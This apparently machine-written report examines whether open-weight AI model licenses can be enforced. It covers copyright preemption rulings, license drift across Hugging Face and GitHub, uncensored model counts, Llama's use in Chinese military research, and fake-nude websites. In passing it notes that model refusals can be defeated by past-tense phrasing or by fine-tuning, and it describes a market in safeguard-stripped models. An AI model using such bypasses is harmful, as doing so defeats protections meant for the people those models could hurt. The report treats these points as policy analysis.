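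The most important recent ruling against the preemption argument came in the Reddit case. Anthropic had moved the suit to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really about copyright. On March 30, 2026, Judge Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court. She found that Reddit's ban on commercial scraping created duties beyond those in the Copyright Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). Thompson sits in the same federal district as Alsup, and their disagreement matters more to model licenses than one elsewhere would, because Meta's Llama licenses specify California law and California courts.

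Her ruling gives developers limited help. She was deciding which court should hear the case, and her use of the extra-element test seems to leave Alsup's broader argument unanswered. Anthropic raised preemption again in state court. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reported that the two companies argued about it for nearly two hours before another judge in August.

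If Anthropic's argument succeeded completely, it could weaken the terms that restrict how customers use its own models. Henderson and Lemley had predicted this sort of conflict. Companies that train on scraped data benefit when courts refuse to enforce website terms, so they have a reason not to test their own terms in court.

### Why safety terms are stronger than non-compete terms

Preemption most threatens clauses that forbid people to use a model or its output to build a competitor. Stability AI's license for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has such a clause. Llama 2's license had one too, but Meta dropped it from the Llama 3.1 license.

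Henderson and Lemley compare these clauses to Genius's terms. A developer does not own its model's output, and often tells users that they do, yet it tries to control who may copy that output and what they may make from it. Many developers also defend their training on other people's work as fair use, which makes them unsympathetic plaintiffs when they try to stop others from doing the same.

Non-compete terms also have legal problems besides preemption. A court can refuse to enforce a copyright if its owner uses it to control something the copyright does not cover. In a leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the license barred customers from competing for 99 years. Antitrust courts are also more suspicious of a company that deals only with people who promise not to compete than of one that refuses to deal at all.

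Terms that allow only non-commercial use have a better chance of surviving express preemption. The court in *ProCD* enforced one, and some courts treat such terms much like a promise to pay for commercial use, which usually survives.

Specific safety terms probably have the best chance of surviving preemption by copyright law. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, protects their privacy and their control over their names and faces, which has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley draw on a case in which the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers in its advertising. The surfers' claim survived preemption because the company, besides republishing the photograph, had named them and sold copies of the T-shirts they were wearing. A developer could similarly argue that it objects to what the user did to the victim, and that the copying is incidental.

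Alsup left some room for this argument, since he wrote that copyright law should not override state privacy laws. But a company, not a legislature, writes a license, and Alsup objected that a company had imposed private rules on the public. A judge who shares that concern might still reject a license term that serves a good purpose.

A term's wording also affects whether it is enforceable. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once told users that it would collect from them any money it lost because they infringed someone's intellectual property. Henderson and Lemley think a claim under that clause would closely resemble the ones that failed in *Genius* and *X Corp.* A narrow ban on writing malicious code would be more likely to hold up in court.

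Developers also have more commercial reason to sue a competitor than someone who uses a model to harass people, so the clauses they are most likely to sue over, those restricting competitors, may be the hardest to enforce.

### Hacking and anti-circumvention laws

Two federal statutes might fill the gap. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing computers without authorization.

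Published weights have no digital lock. Many models refuse harmful requests, but Henderson and Lemley think a developer would have a weak argument that these refusals amount to a lock, because they are so fragile. Users can sometimes defeat them just by putting a request in the past tense. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing such safeguards, or fine-tuning a model in ways that avoid them, is not circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

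A New York judge took a similarly narrow view in December 2025, ruling that a company does not violate the anti-circumvention rules by ignoring robots.txt, a file that website operators use to tell automated visitors to stay out (Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). A license file is even less of a barrier to access than robots.txt.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, doesn't help developers enforce a model license either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access to a computer system does not violate the Act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Some scholars argue that removing a model's refusals could still count as unauthorized access to a closed area. Henderson and Lemley reply that an open-weight developer has already given the user the whole model. Someone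 who uses the model to attack another company's computers may well violate the Act, with or without a license that forbids it.

State law gives developers few other ways to enforce use restrictions. In California, at least, a claim for interfering with a developer's computers requires harm to those computers, and people run downloaded weights on their own machines. Trade secret law does not protect weights that the developer has published without an enforceable duty of secrecy.

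### Outside the United States

This kind of preemption arises from the US federal system, so a court applying another country's contract law would not face the same question. That could make a clicked agreement easier to enforce abroad. But foreign contract law also generally requires an agreement, and legal scholars cited by Henderson and Lemley have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights in Canada and the European Union.

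Unlike US law, EU law gives a separate right to people who invest in compiling a database. A developer could try to claim this right over model weights, but weights don't fit the idea of a database well because nobody can look up individual entries in them.

### Problems in the drafting

Some weaknesses come from the licenses themselves. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licensing, raised several in a blog post about BigScience's Open RAIL-M license, *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. One is that the license does not specify who may enforce the restrictions that each distributor has to pass on. In his example, BigScience releases a model, a second company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass another person online. The license leaves unclear whether the victim, the second company or BigScience would have the right to sue.

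The license also obliges distributors to "require" their users to comply. This could mean putting the restrictions in a contract or taking violators to court, and Mitchell could argue for either reading. Mitchell thinks a stronger license would make users agree explicitly, oblige distributors to enforce the terms and report suspected violations, and let people harmed by misuse sue.

Better drafting could fix all of that. Vagueness in the restrictions themselves is harder to fix, because a developer that wants to cover every harmful use will use broad words. The license for Stable Diffusion 2, for example, forbids uses that would "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Defamation has a settled legal meaning, but "disparage" also covers a cartoonist mocking a senator. Courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. Among the doubts about enforceability,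 Henderson and Lemley cite an early critique by another lawyer, Kate Downing, *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"* (2023).

Unclear or overbroad terms also burden people who try to obey them more than people who don't. Meta's Llama 3.2 policy forbids users to circumvent safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. A university's lawyers may take that ban seriously even though a criminal will ignore it.

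A different problem arises when a developer publishes a list of forbidden uses but releases the weights under a permissive license. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, while 223 were released under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Alibaba's Qwen models made up nearly a fifth of the sample, and most used Apache 2.0. Alibaba's website has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licenses refer to it.

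Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 does not allow such a policy. Section 2 grants broad rights to use, modify and distribute the work, and section 4 lists the conditions for redistribution, none of which concerns harmful use. They also cite section 9 as evidence that users need not accept anything, but that section covers warranties and support. However, section 4 lets people who modify a work add terms to their own version, so a company that fine-tunes an Apache-licensed model could add restrictions.

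Their main point still holds for the original developer. Once it has given everyone permission to use the weights for any purpose, it can't easily take some of that permission back on another web page. Chae and colleagues propose a rewritten Apache license for models that attaches the use policy as part of the agreement. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes even the application of these licenses to weights as "a matter of active debate".

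### What a court could order

A developer that proved copyright infringement could get damages and a court order to stop the use and destroy the copies. If it had registered its copyright in time, it could claim damages within a range set by statute, without proving any loss, and might recover its lawyers' fees.

Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and a company that gave its model away will struggle to show one. A judge might still order the user to stop, or to delete the files if the license requires it. Mitchell points out that an individual may have little to offer beyond a promise, backed by a court order, not to violate the license again. The legal fees would far exceed the value of that promise.

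A license is easier to enforce when the parties know each other, as a dispute over a negotiated license shows. Fastcase, which had licensed data to the AI company Alexi, accused it of going beyond the permitted uses, terminated the license and sued. Alexi argued that the agreement allowed what it was doing, and in December 2025 it asked for an emergency order restoring the position before the termination (Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*). Unlike Fastcase, the developer of an open-weight model often has no contract with a named company and no license whose termination the user would want reversed.

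### A re-uploaded copy with an MIT license

Suppose a developer releases a voice-cloning model under a responsible AI license that forbids impersonating people without their consent. Everyone who downloads it from the official page has to click to accept the license. One of them posts the weights on another site and replaces the license with the MIT license. A third person downloads that copy and uses it to make a recording in which a local doctor appears to endorse a diet pill.

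The developer has no good contract claim against the person who made the recording, because that person never saw the original terms and the only license they received permits almost anything.

A copyright claim would be better, but it requires the developer to own a copyright in the weights. The uploader could not give away the developer's rights, so the MIT license would not give the user permission. The user's good faith would not excuse the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. The user could answer that the developer's license is open to anyone who receives the model. But that license includes the ban on impersonation, so the court would have to decide whether the ban is a condition or only a promise. If it is a condition, the developer could get a court order against further use and perhaps damages.

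The uploader is easier to sue because they clicked to accept the license and promised to pass on its restrictions. The developer could sue for breach of contract and ask a judge to order the uploader to take the copy down. Copyright law is more likely to preempt this claim than one about impersonation, because a duty to attach certain terms when redistributing a file is close to what copyright already governs. The developer would also have to find the uploader, who may have used a false name, and an order against the uploader would not cover copies others had already downloaded.

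The doctor can't rely on the license against the person who made the recording, since that person never agreed to it. A claim against the uploader would depend on whether the license lets outsiders enforce it, a question Mitchell found unanswered. But many US states let people sue when someone uses their identity in advertising without permission, so the doctor could seek compensation and an order to stop using the recording. That is the strongest claim anyone has in this example, and it would be just as strong if the developer had released the model under the MIT license.

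## Whether the terms survive copying and modification

The uploader in the voice-cloning example swapped the license on purpose. Terms can also be lost by accident, because everyone who copies, retrains or builds on a model has to attach them again. Researchers call the loss or replacement of terms "license drift". It matters more for models than for drugs, because a statute sets a drug seller's duties regardless of the packet's label, while a license may not bind someone who never saw it.

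### How a restriction should travel

The *Gemma Terms of Use* cover versions of Google's open-weight Gemma models before Gemma 4. They require anyone who redistributes a model or a modified version to pass on the restrictions and a copy of the terms, much as BigScience's and Meta's licenses do. The distributor must also prominently mark any changed files and, unless users only reach the model as an online service, include a text file with the address of the terms.

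These duties apply even to offering the model as an online service, which counts as distribution. They also cover a separate model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma, because that model counts as a derivative, although the output itself does not.

Suppose one developer fine-tunes an older Gemma model on veterinary records, a second compresses the result to fit on a phone, and a third builds it into an app for farmers. The restrictions reach the farmer only if all three developers pass them on. If each developer independently did so 90% of the time, the restrictions would reach the farmer about 73% of the time. If each did so half the time, that figure would fall to about 12%.

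The terms can be lost at any of these steps. On Hugging Face, uploaders declare the license in the model card's metadata, and they may leave the entry blank or choose the wrong license. Some name a license without its version number. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes this omission as legally ambiguous. App developers often publish their code on the code-sharing site GitHub, and may choose a license for it without considering the model's license.

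Terms can also accumulate. NVIDIA offers one hosted model under its own trial terms and model license, and lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and Gemma's prohibited-use policy as additional information. A user would have to read all five documents to find out what they may not do.

### From one model to the next

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and compared the license labels of modified models with those of the models they came from. The labels differed in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licenses to permissive licenses or copyleft ones, which require modified versions to carry the same license. Gemma's label most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restriction on sexual chatbots.

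About 85% of pairs kept the same label, but most labels in the data are MIT or Apache 2.0, and a model that starts under Apache 2.0 has no use restriction to lose. The rate for restrictive licenses alone could be much lower.

Gemma's terms let people put different terms on their own modifications as long as the original restrictions still apply, so a changed label does not prove a breach. An Apache label might cover only the modifications, and someone who downloads the model would have no easy way to tell whether it does.

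Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits favor openness strongly enough to outweigh any fear of enforcement. Their findings also point to inattention. A modified model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of modified models have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A person who lets software write the card has probably not weighed the legal risk of changing the license.

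### From a model to an application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licenses into finished software. They gathered license data on 1.6 million models and about 365,000 datasets, then searched GitHub for projects that used any of 9,112 popular models. They kept only projects whose code loaded a model, which left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models. They then ran a scanner over each project's license and notice files.

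Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's license under the researchers' rules. Most use restrictions are in AI-specific licenses, and only 0.4% of the links from models with these licenses led to an application that also had an AI-specific license. Most of the other applications had permissive licenses.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on one rule, which treats a permissively licensed application as having dropped an AI-specific license. That pattern accounts for 109,214 of the violations, and without it the rate would be about 5%. Jewitt and colleagues also tried two older sets of compatibility rules and found violations in only 3.2% and 1.1% of links. They argue that the older rules, written for ordinary software, don't account for restrictions on use. That seems right, but it doesn't show that every application counted under the new rule has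 dropped the model's terms.

An application's license normally covers the developer's own code. As Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge, a developer can put that code under a different license and still comply by including the model's original terms. For example, a project could have an MIT license for its code and a copy of the Llama license in a separate file. The scanner could detect several licenses in one project, so it should have found most such copies, and the 0.4% figure suggests they are rare. It could have missed terms that a developer linked to from an introductory page or put in a website's terms of service.

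Many of the projects may not distribute a model at all. The researchers looked for code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name, which usually contains no weights and downloads them from Hugging Face when somebody runs it. People who distribute the model must pass on the terms, but naming a model in code probably doesn't count as distributing it. The license is still available on the model's original page, but users may never look there because the program downloads the weights for them.

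The 0.4% figure is therefore good evidence that application developers seldom show users a model's restrictions, but weaker evidence that they are breaking the license.

Copyleft terms survived more often, with 25.3% of links from copyleft models leading to a copyleft application. Programmers have had decades to get used to copyleft, so familiarity may help terms survive. But some of these developers would have chosen copyleft for their own code whatever model they used.

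### Non-commercial terms over two steps

The same data allow a rough estimate for a longer chain. Among datasets with non-commercial licenses, 20.7% of links led to a model in the same license category. Among models with non-commercial licenses, 6.7% of links led to an application in that category. If the two steps are independent, the share that keeps the category throughout is

0.207 × 0.067 ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4%.

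Out of 1,000 such chains, about 207 would still have a non-commercial license at the model stage and about 14 at the application stage.

The 1.4% estimate assumes that the two rates are independent, which may well be wrong. Developers who respect a dataset's terms may attract users who also read licenses, in which case more would survive. The two rates also come from different groups of models, since the application step covers only popular ones. Finally, the study separates plain non-commercial licenses from those that also require sharing on the same terms, so a model that moved from one to the other would leave its category but keep the ban on commercial use. The true figure could therefore be several times higher than 1.4%, though that would still be low.

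It is also unsettled whether a dataset's license binds a model trained on the data, so some of the developers who dropped the label may have had no duty to keep it.

### What the 52% figure counts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an even higher rate of licensing problems in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*. They linked 12,180 GitHub projects to 3,988 models and 708 datasets, forming 68,778 supply chains, and found at least one license conflict in 35,726 of those chains (52%).

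Wang and colleagues define a conflict broadly. They count any case where a license permits something that the previous license in the chain forbids, or omits something that license requires, and they also count missing licenses. The most common conflict between an application and a model, at 23.5%, was an application with no license using a model under Apache 2.0. The second most common, at about 15%, was an MIT-licensed application using an Apache-licensed model. They count this second pairing because the two licenses differ on patents and attribution, but programmers routinely combine MIT and Apache software, and neither license restricts harmful uses.

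AI-specific licenses rank low among the most common license conflicts. Only one, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M license, is among the ten most common conflicts between applications and models, and it accounts for 0.89% of them. Models released under an Apache license but built on Llama 2 account for 4.08% of the conflicts between modified models and their base models. Wang and colleagues write that a substantial portion of the conflicts involves AI-specific licenses. Rarer pairings might add up to that, but the most common ones give the claim little support. The 52% figure shows that licensing is untidy throughout the supply chain, but it is little help in estimating how often use restrictions disappear.

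### Neglect or evasion

Developers also drop terms that are easy to keep. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labeled with one of three permissive licenses, which require little more than keeping the license text and copyright notice. They found that 95.8% lacked the full license text. Even when a model had both the text and a notice, linked applications kept the notice in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%).

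Large organizations did no better, as only seven of 462 permissively labeled models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organizations on Hugging Face had both the license text and a copyright notice. Neglect is the most likely reason for the omissions, since these companies have lawyers and no obvious reason to hide an Apache license. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face's design contributes, because the license appears there mainly as an entry on the model card, whereas GitHub projects by convention include a license file.

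The audit covers only models whose training data and later uses the researchers could trace. Just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare a training dataset, and developers of the rest could keep notices at a higher or lower rate.

The replies to Wang and colleagues also suggest neglect. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to developers, mostly of popular projects. Developers confirmed 11, rejected nine and had not answered the other 40. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licenses, and developers had fixed four of those six. Some developers evidently had not noticed the model's terms and were willing to correct the mistake once told. The 40 unanswered reports are harder to interpret, because the developers may have been indifferent, disagreed or not read the message.

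Developers also seldom discuss whether a project's license is compatible with its model's. Only six of 337 sampled license discussions on GitHub were about this.

### How many models carry restrictions

License drift matters less if few models have use restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) documented rapid early growth in RAILs on Hugging Face. Image models accounted for much of this growth, after the developers of Stable Diffusion chose such a license. A year later, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count on a much larger collection. The table adds the share of AI-specific licenses that Jewitt and colleagues found in 2025.

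| Date | Licenses counted | Share of models with a license |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | RAILs | 1% |
| January 2023 | RAILs | 10% |
| January 2024 | RAILs | 24% |
| April 2025 | All AI-specific licenses | 19% |
| 2025 | Licenses with use restrictions | 12.1% |

The two 2025 figures differ, probably because the researchers sorted licenses differently, but both are below the January 2024 share. The number of restricted models still grew, from 41,700 under RAILs in January 2024 to about 78,000 in the 2025 count (12.1% of nearly 650,000 licensed models). McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models but not of their share.

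Counting models gives an obscure experiment the same weight as a model that millions of people download. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) instead used Hugging Face's download records and classified in detail the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads. Models whose licenses include acceptable use policies received 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. A chart caption in the paper describes such licenses as the main replacement for open-use licenses, but the yearly figures do not show this for recent years.

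The caption may describe the whole period since 2020, when licenses of this kind hardly existed. If so, they gained share at first and then lost some of it. Nearly a third of the 2025 downloads were of models with no documented license, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

### The return to permissive licenses

Several major developers have since dropped use restrictions from new releases. In April 2026, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0 and promised that developers could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, also under Apache 2.0. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already switched, releasing its V3 model with use restrictions but its later R1 model under the MIT license.

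Not every developer has moved in this direction. McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion went from a license with use restrictions to an open-source license and then back.

Users have also moved toward less restricted models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. By March 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times, about twice as often as Meta's Llama models. Qwen was also the base for 69% of new modified models in February, while Llama's share had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Chae and colleagues found that most of the popular Qwen models use Apache 2.0.

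The license was probably not the main reason for the switch. Lambert and Brand attribute Qwen's lead to its many models of different sizes, and small models account for much of the traffic. Restricted models also remain in wide use, since people continue to build on older Gemma and Llama versions, which keep their original terms.

This mixture makes labels harder to check. An Apache label on a modified Gemma 4 model is probably correct, while the same label on a modified Gemma 3 model may mean that someone dropped Google's restrictions. A user who knows only that the model is "based on Gemma" can't tell which applies. Future surveys may also report less license drift because fewer new models come with restrictions that could be dropped.

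### Tracking labels and tracking use

All of these studies measure what developers write about licenses, so readers can't infer a rate of misuse from the 35.5% or the 0.4%. The farmers' app in the earlier example may have lost Gemma's terms at the first step and still be harmless, because it only answers questions about sheep. A person who wants to harass someone with a model can also leave its license file untouched and ignore it.

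Software can help repair the labels. A prototype that Jewitt and colleagues built in 2025 could suggest a compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts it found between models and applications. McDuff and colleagues run a website that generates RAILs, and people used it to create 308 licenses in 14 months. Each license has a permanent identifier and a scannable code, so a later user who finds either can look up the original terms.

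Tracking whether people obey the terms is much harder, and McDuff and colleagues argue that the tools for it are "severely lacking". A code scanner can find that a project uses a restricted model, but may be unable to tell what the project uses it for. They propose several lines of work:

- **Public reporting.** Forums where people report suspected violations would work much as they do for open-source software.
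- **Fingerprints.** A hidden trait in a model could identify it, or a model built from it, even after someone has removed the license.
- **Watermarks.** A hidden pattern in a model's output could help to trace text or images back to the model.

Fingerprints would help most with the mislabeling that the surveys measure. If they survive fine-tuning, they could show that a model labeled MIT descends from one with a use restriction, and a host could then correct the label.

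Watermarks could give more direct evidence of how a model was used, because investigators could check the fake recording or defamatory article itself. But some watermarks depend on the software that generates the output, and a person running downloaded weights can choose software that leaves the watermark out. Even a reliable watermark would identify only the model, and investigators would still have to find out who made the recording when thousands of people may have a copy of the weights.

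McDuff and colleagues also expect that, without workable tracking, some developers will turn to training methods that make a model perform badly at forbidden tasks. Such a safeguard is part of the weights, so every exact copy has it, even one that has lost its license. But further training may undo it, as with other safeguards in open weights.

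## Who notices violations and who acts

The developer of an open-weight model usually learns of a violation from somebody else, though this may change if fingerprints and watermarks become reliable. For now, an outsider has to come across the misuse and then identify the model used, which is often harder.

These outsiders include researchers who search public code and model sites, analysts who read technical papers, journalists, victims, and the schools or police that victims complain to. Each sees only part of what happened. A researcher browsing Hugging Face can see that somebody has published an altered model, but can rarely tell what anyone did with it. A victim knows about the harm but not which model produced it. A person who drafts scam emails with a downloaded model may escape the notice of all these groups, because the emails look like any others and the sender publishes nothing.

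### Counting models without safeguards

Before publishing the weights, large developers generally train their models to refuse some harmful requests. Other people republish versions that no longer refuse, usually called uncensored models, and two research teams have tried to count them.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 17,727 candidate models by searching Hugging Face by keyword and going through everything that 15 prolific publishers had posted. An AI model sorted these and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are smaller files that run on ordinary computers.

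That works out at 2.4 copies per original, though the number varies widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one publisher's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Copying is much more concentrated than publishing. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, while 61% of the publishers released only one model. The supply of new originals has also grown, from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

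A year earlier, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on the same site, using a classifier based on how models and datasets were related. For example, the classifier could mark a model trained on a dataset of toxic text as uncensored even when the model's page didn't mention safeguards.

Their figure is more than three times 10a Labs' 3,471, mostly because it is a total and 3,471 is only part of one.

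| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Models published | March 2022 to mid-2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Everything else | 2,951 | 4,196 (3,471 originals, 547 merged models, 178 datasets) |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,360 |

The totals are close partly by coincidence, because the two teams covered different periods and used different definitions. 10a Labs looked for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, while Lin and colleagues also included models that never had any. The most popular "uncensored" model on Lin and colleagues' list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that the French company Mistral released without safeguards. Their download figures are therefore a poor measure of demand for models whose safeguards were removed.

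Neither total is a count of license violations. According to 10a Labs, Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models each account for roughly 30% of the uncensored repositories. Uncensoring a recent Llama model breaks Meta's ban on removing safety measures, but doing the same to a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 probably breaks no license.

### What the host flagged

Lin and colleagues found that 1,916 of their 11,598 models (16.5%) carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label, which they interpret as a sign that Hugging Face had found a content policy violation. The label is only a warning, and the models were still on the site when the researchers counted them. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face's moderators may delete material, but they rely on user reports and do not screen uploads in advance.

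Many of the models in the other 83.5%, including Mistral's, may break none of the host's rules, so the host didn't necessarily miss them. Still, the figure suggests that a developer can't count on the host to notice when someone strips a model and republishes it.

Removal also comes late, if at all. One of the three largest copying accounts, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't explain why, and the owner may have deleted the account. 10a Labs reports that other copies of those models are still circulating. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list were also available on at least one of five other hosting sites.

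### What people build with the models

Applications show more about how models are used than the models themselves do. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub projects that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, or for content that depends on the lack of safeguards. Lin and colleagues had earlier found 229 such projects and classed only 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling.

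The lower figure was checked more carefully. Two security professionals reviewed the projects for Lin and colleagues and had to agree on each one, whereas 10a Labs relied on a single pass by an AI model and did not measure its accuracy. The 10a Labs study also covers a later period, when developers were creating these applications much faster, so the share of malicious ones may actually have risen. Its 25% figure is best treated as a rough estimate that could be much too high or much too low. Even in 10a Labs' data, general chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and only nine projects were dedicated malware generators.

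Both teams could see only what programmers had chosen to publish. Someone running a fraud has little reason to post the code on GitHub, so these percentages don't describe criminal use in general.

Lin and colleagues came closest to measuring actual license violations when they turned to commercial websites. They started from 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and narrowed these to 188 likely candidates. By looking at settings pages, user discussions and network traffic, they identified the underlying models for 65. Of these, 52 applications ran on 98 uncensored open models. Twenty-five of the 98 models had licenses that ruled out commercial use, and 25 of the 52 applications used them anyway. (More than a quarter of the 52 applications were free to use, so a court might not regard every case as commercial.)

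Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with subscriptions from $19.99 a month, had renamed its models, so Lin and colleagues had to identify them from users' posts on the service's discussion board. A developer could investigate in the same way, one application at a time. But Lin and colleagues could establish a violation of a commercial term because this required knowing only that a business used the model. To show that someone had broken a ban on harassment or fraud, they would have needed to see what the model produced and what the user did with it.

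### Llama in Chinese military research

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a military model called ChatBIT (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions.

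Finding this out required no spying, because the researchers had described the model in a paper. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, went through that paper and others in Chinese journals. His own account, Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, appeared on the same day as the Reuters story and describes several more cases:

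- Engineers at AVIC, a state-owned aerospace and defense group, used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming tactics in a simulation and reported scores 25–31% higher.
- Researchers at an institute under NORINCO, an arms maker under US sanctions, explored Llama 2 for controlling simulated troops.
- Experts were studying Llama-based models for police work, including in the city of Yueqing.

None of these groups hid the model's name, so they presumably did not expect the license to cause them trouble. A military laboratory that wanted to keep its use of Llama secret could have done so by not mentioning the model in its paper.

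It isn't entirely clear which license ChatBIT's developers broke. Pomfret and Pang write that the developers used Llama 2, and *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a later commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, also names Llama 2. But Pomfret and Pang date that model's release to February 2023, when Meta published the first Llama under research-only terms. Cheung's description of the base model also fits the first version better. Meta did not raise the question of which version was used. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

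Meta also played down the case. In a longer version of the Reuters story, Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a company spokesperson called the alleged role of one "outdated" American model "irrelevant" given how much China was spending on AI. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, said 100,000 records was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the training data of most such models. Meta had an interest in saying so, but Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

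The following Monday, Meta announced that the US government could use Llama for national security. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama's license ruled out military applications. heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* reported that the permission extended to private companies supporting the government's work. Meta was entitled to do this because a company can waive its own license terms, but it could not have lifted a statutory ban for one side.

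Nobody seems to have enforced the license. These accounts contain no report of a lawsuit or a demand that the researchers delete the weights, and Pomfret and Pang note that Meta had limited ways to enforce its terms on a public model. A Pentagon spokesman said only that the department would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities. Even if Meta had won a judgment in California, a Chinese military academy would probably not have complied.

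Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". That fairly describes their effect on the PLA, but probably not on everyone. Meta would have had little reason to announce permission for American agencies and contractors if they had been ignoring the ban. The license probably did matter to them, because a defense contractor has lawyers and a government customer, and is easy for Meta to find.

### Fake nudes and the limits of what victims know

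Somebody nearly always notices the harm from fake nude images. People have adapted openly released image models to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. In a UNICEF survey, 1.2 million children across 11 countries said somebody had targeted them with such an image (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

Victims of deepfake nudes can rarely tell where an image came from. Yvonne Meré, San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) that the images carry no marks linking them to a website. A victim who can't identify the website has no practical way to identify the model behind it or its license.

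Victims can often find out who shared a fake nude of them, so the response tends to target that person. In February 2024, fake nudes of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. The school district expelled eighth graders over the incident, according to a news report cited in the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that a juvenile court in Spain sentenced 15 students over fake nudes of their classmates, while the tool used to make them stayed online. The San Francisco complaint also cites a case at a school in Issaquah, Washington, that ended without charges.

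The license made no apparent difference in any of these cases. A school can discipline a student under its own rules, and a juvenile court applies criminal law. Some image models come with terms that forbid harassment, but a teenager who uploads a photo to a website has probably never seen them. Publishing a safer version wouldn't help much either. The City Attorney's lawyers note that earlier releases, and versions trained to produce pornography, keep circulating after a developer adds safeguards.

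### The case against the websites

In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most-visited websites that create fake nudes. His office found that people had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. The case, *People v. Sol Ecom*, began because some of Chiu's senior litigators, who have teenage daughters, read an article about girls victimized by fake nudes. They texted it to him and asked if they could investigate. Chiu told Mantzarlis that he was surprised nobody had gone after these websites before.

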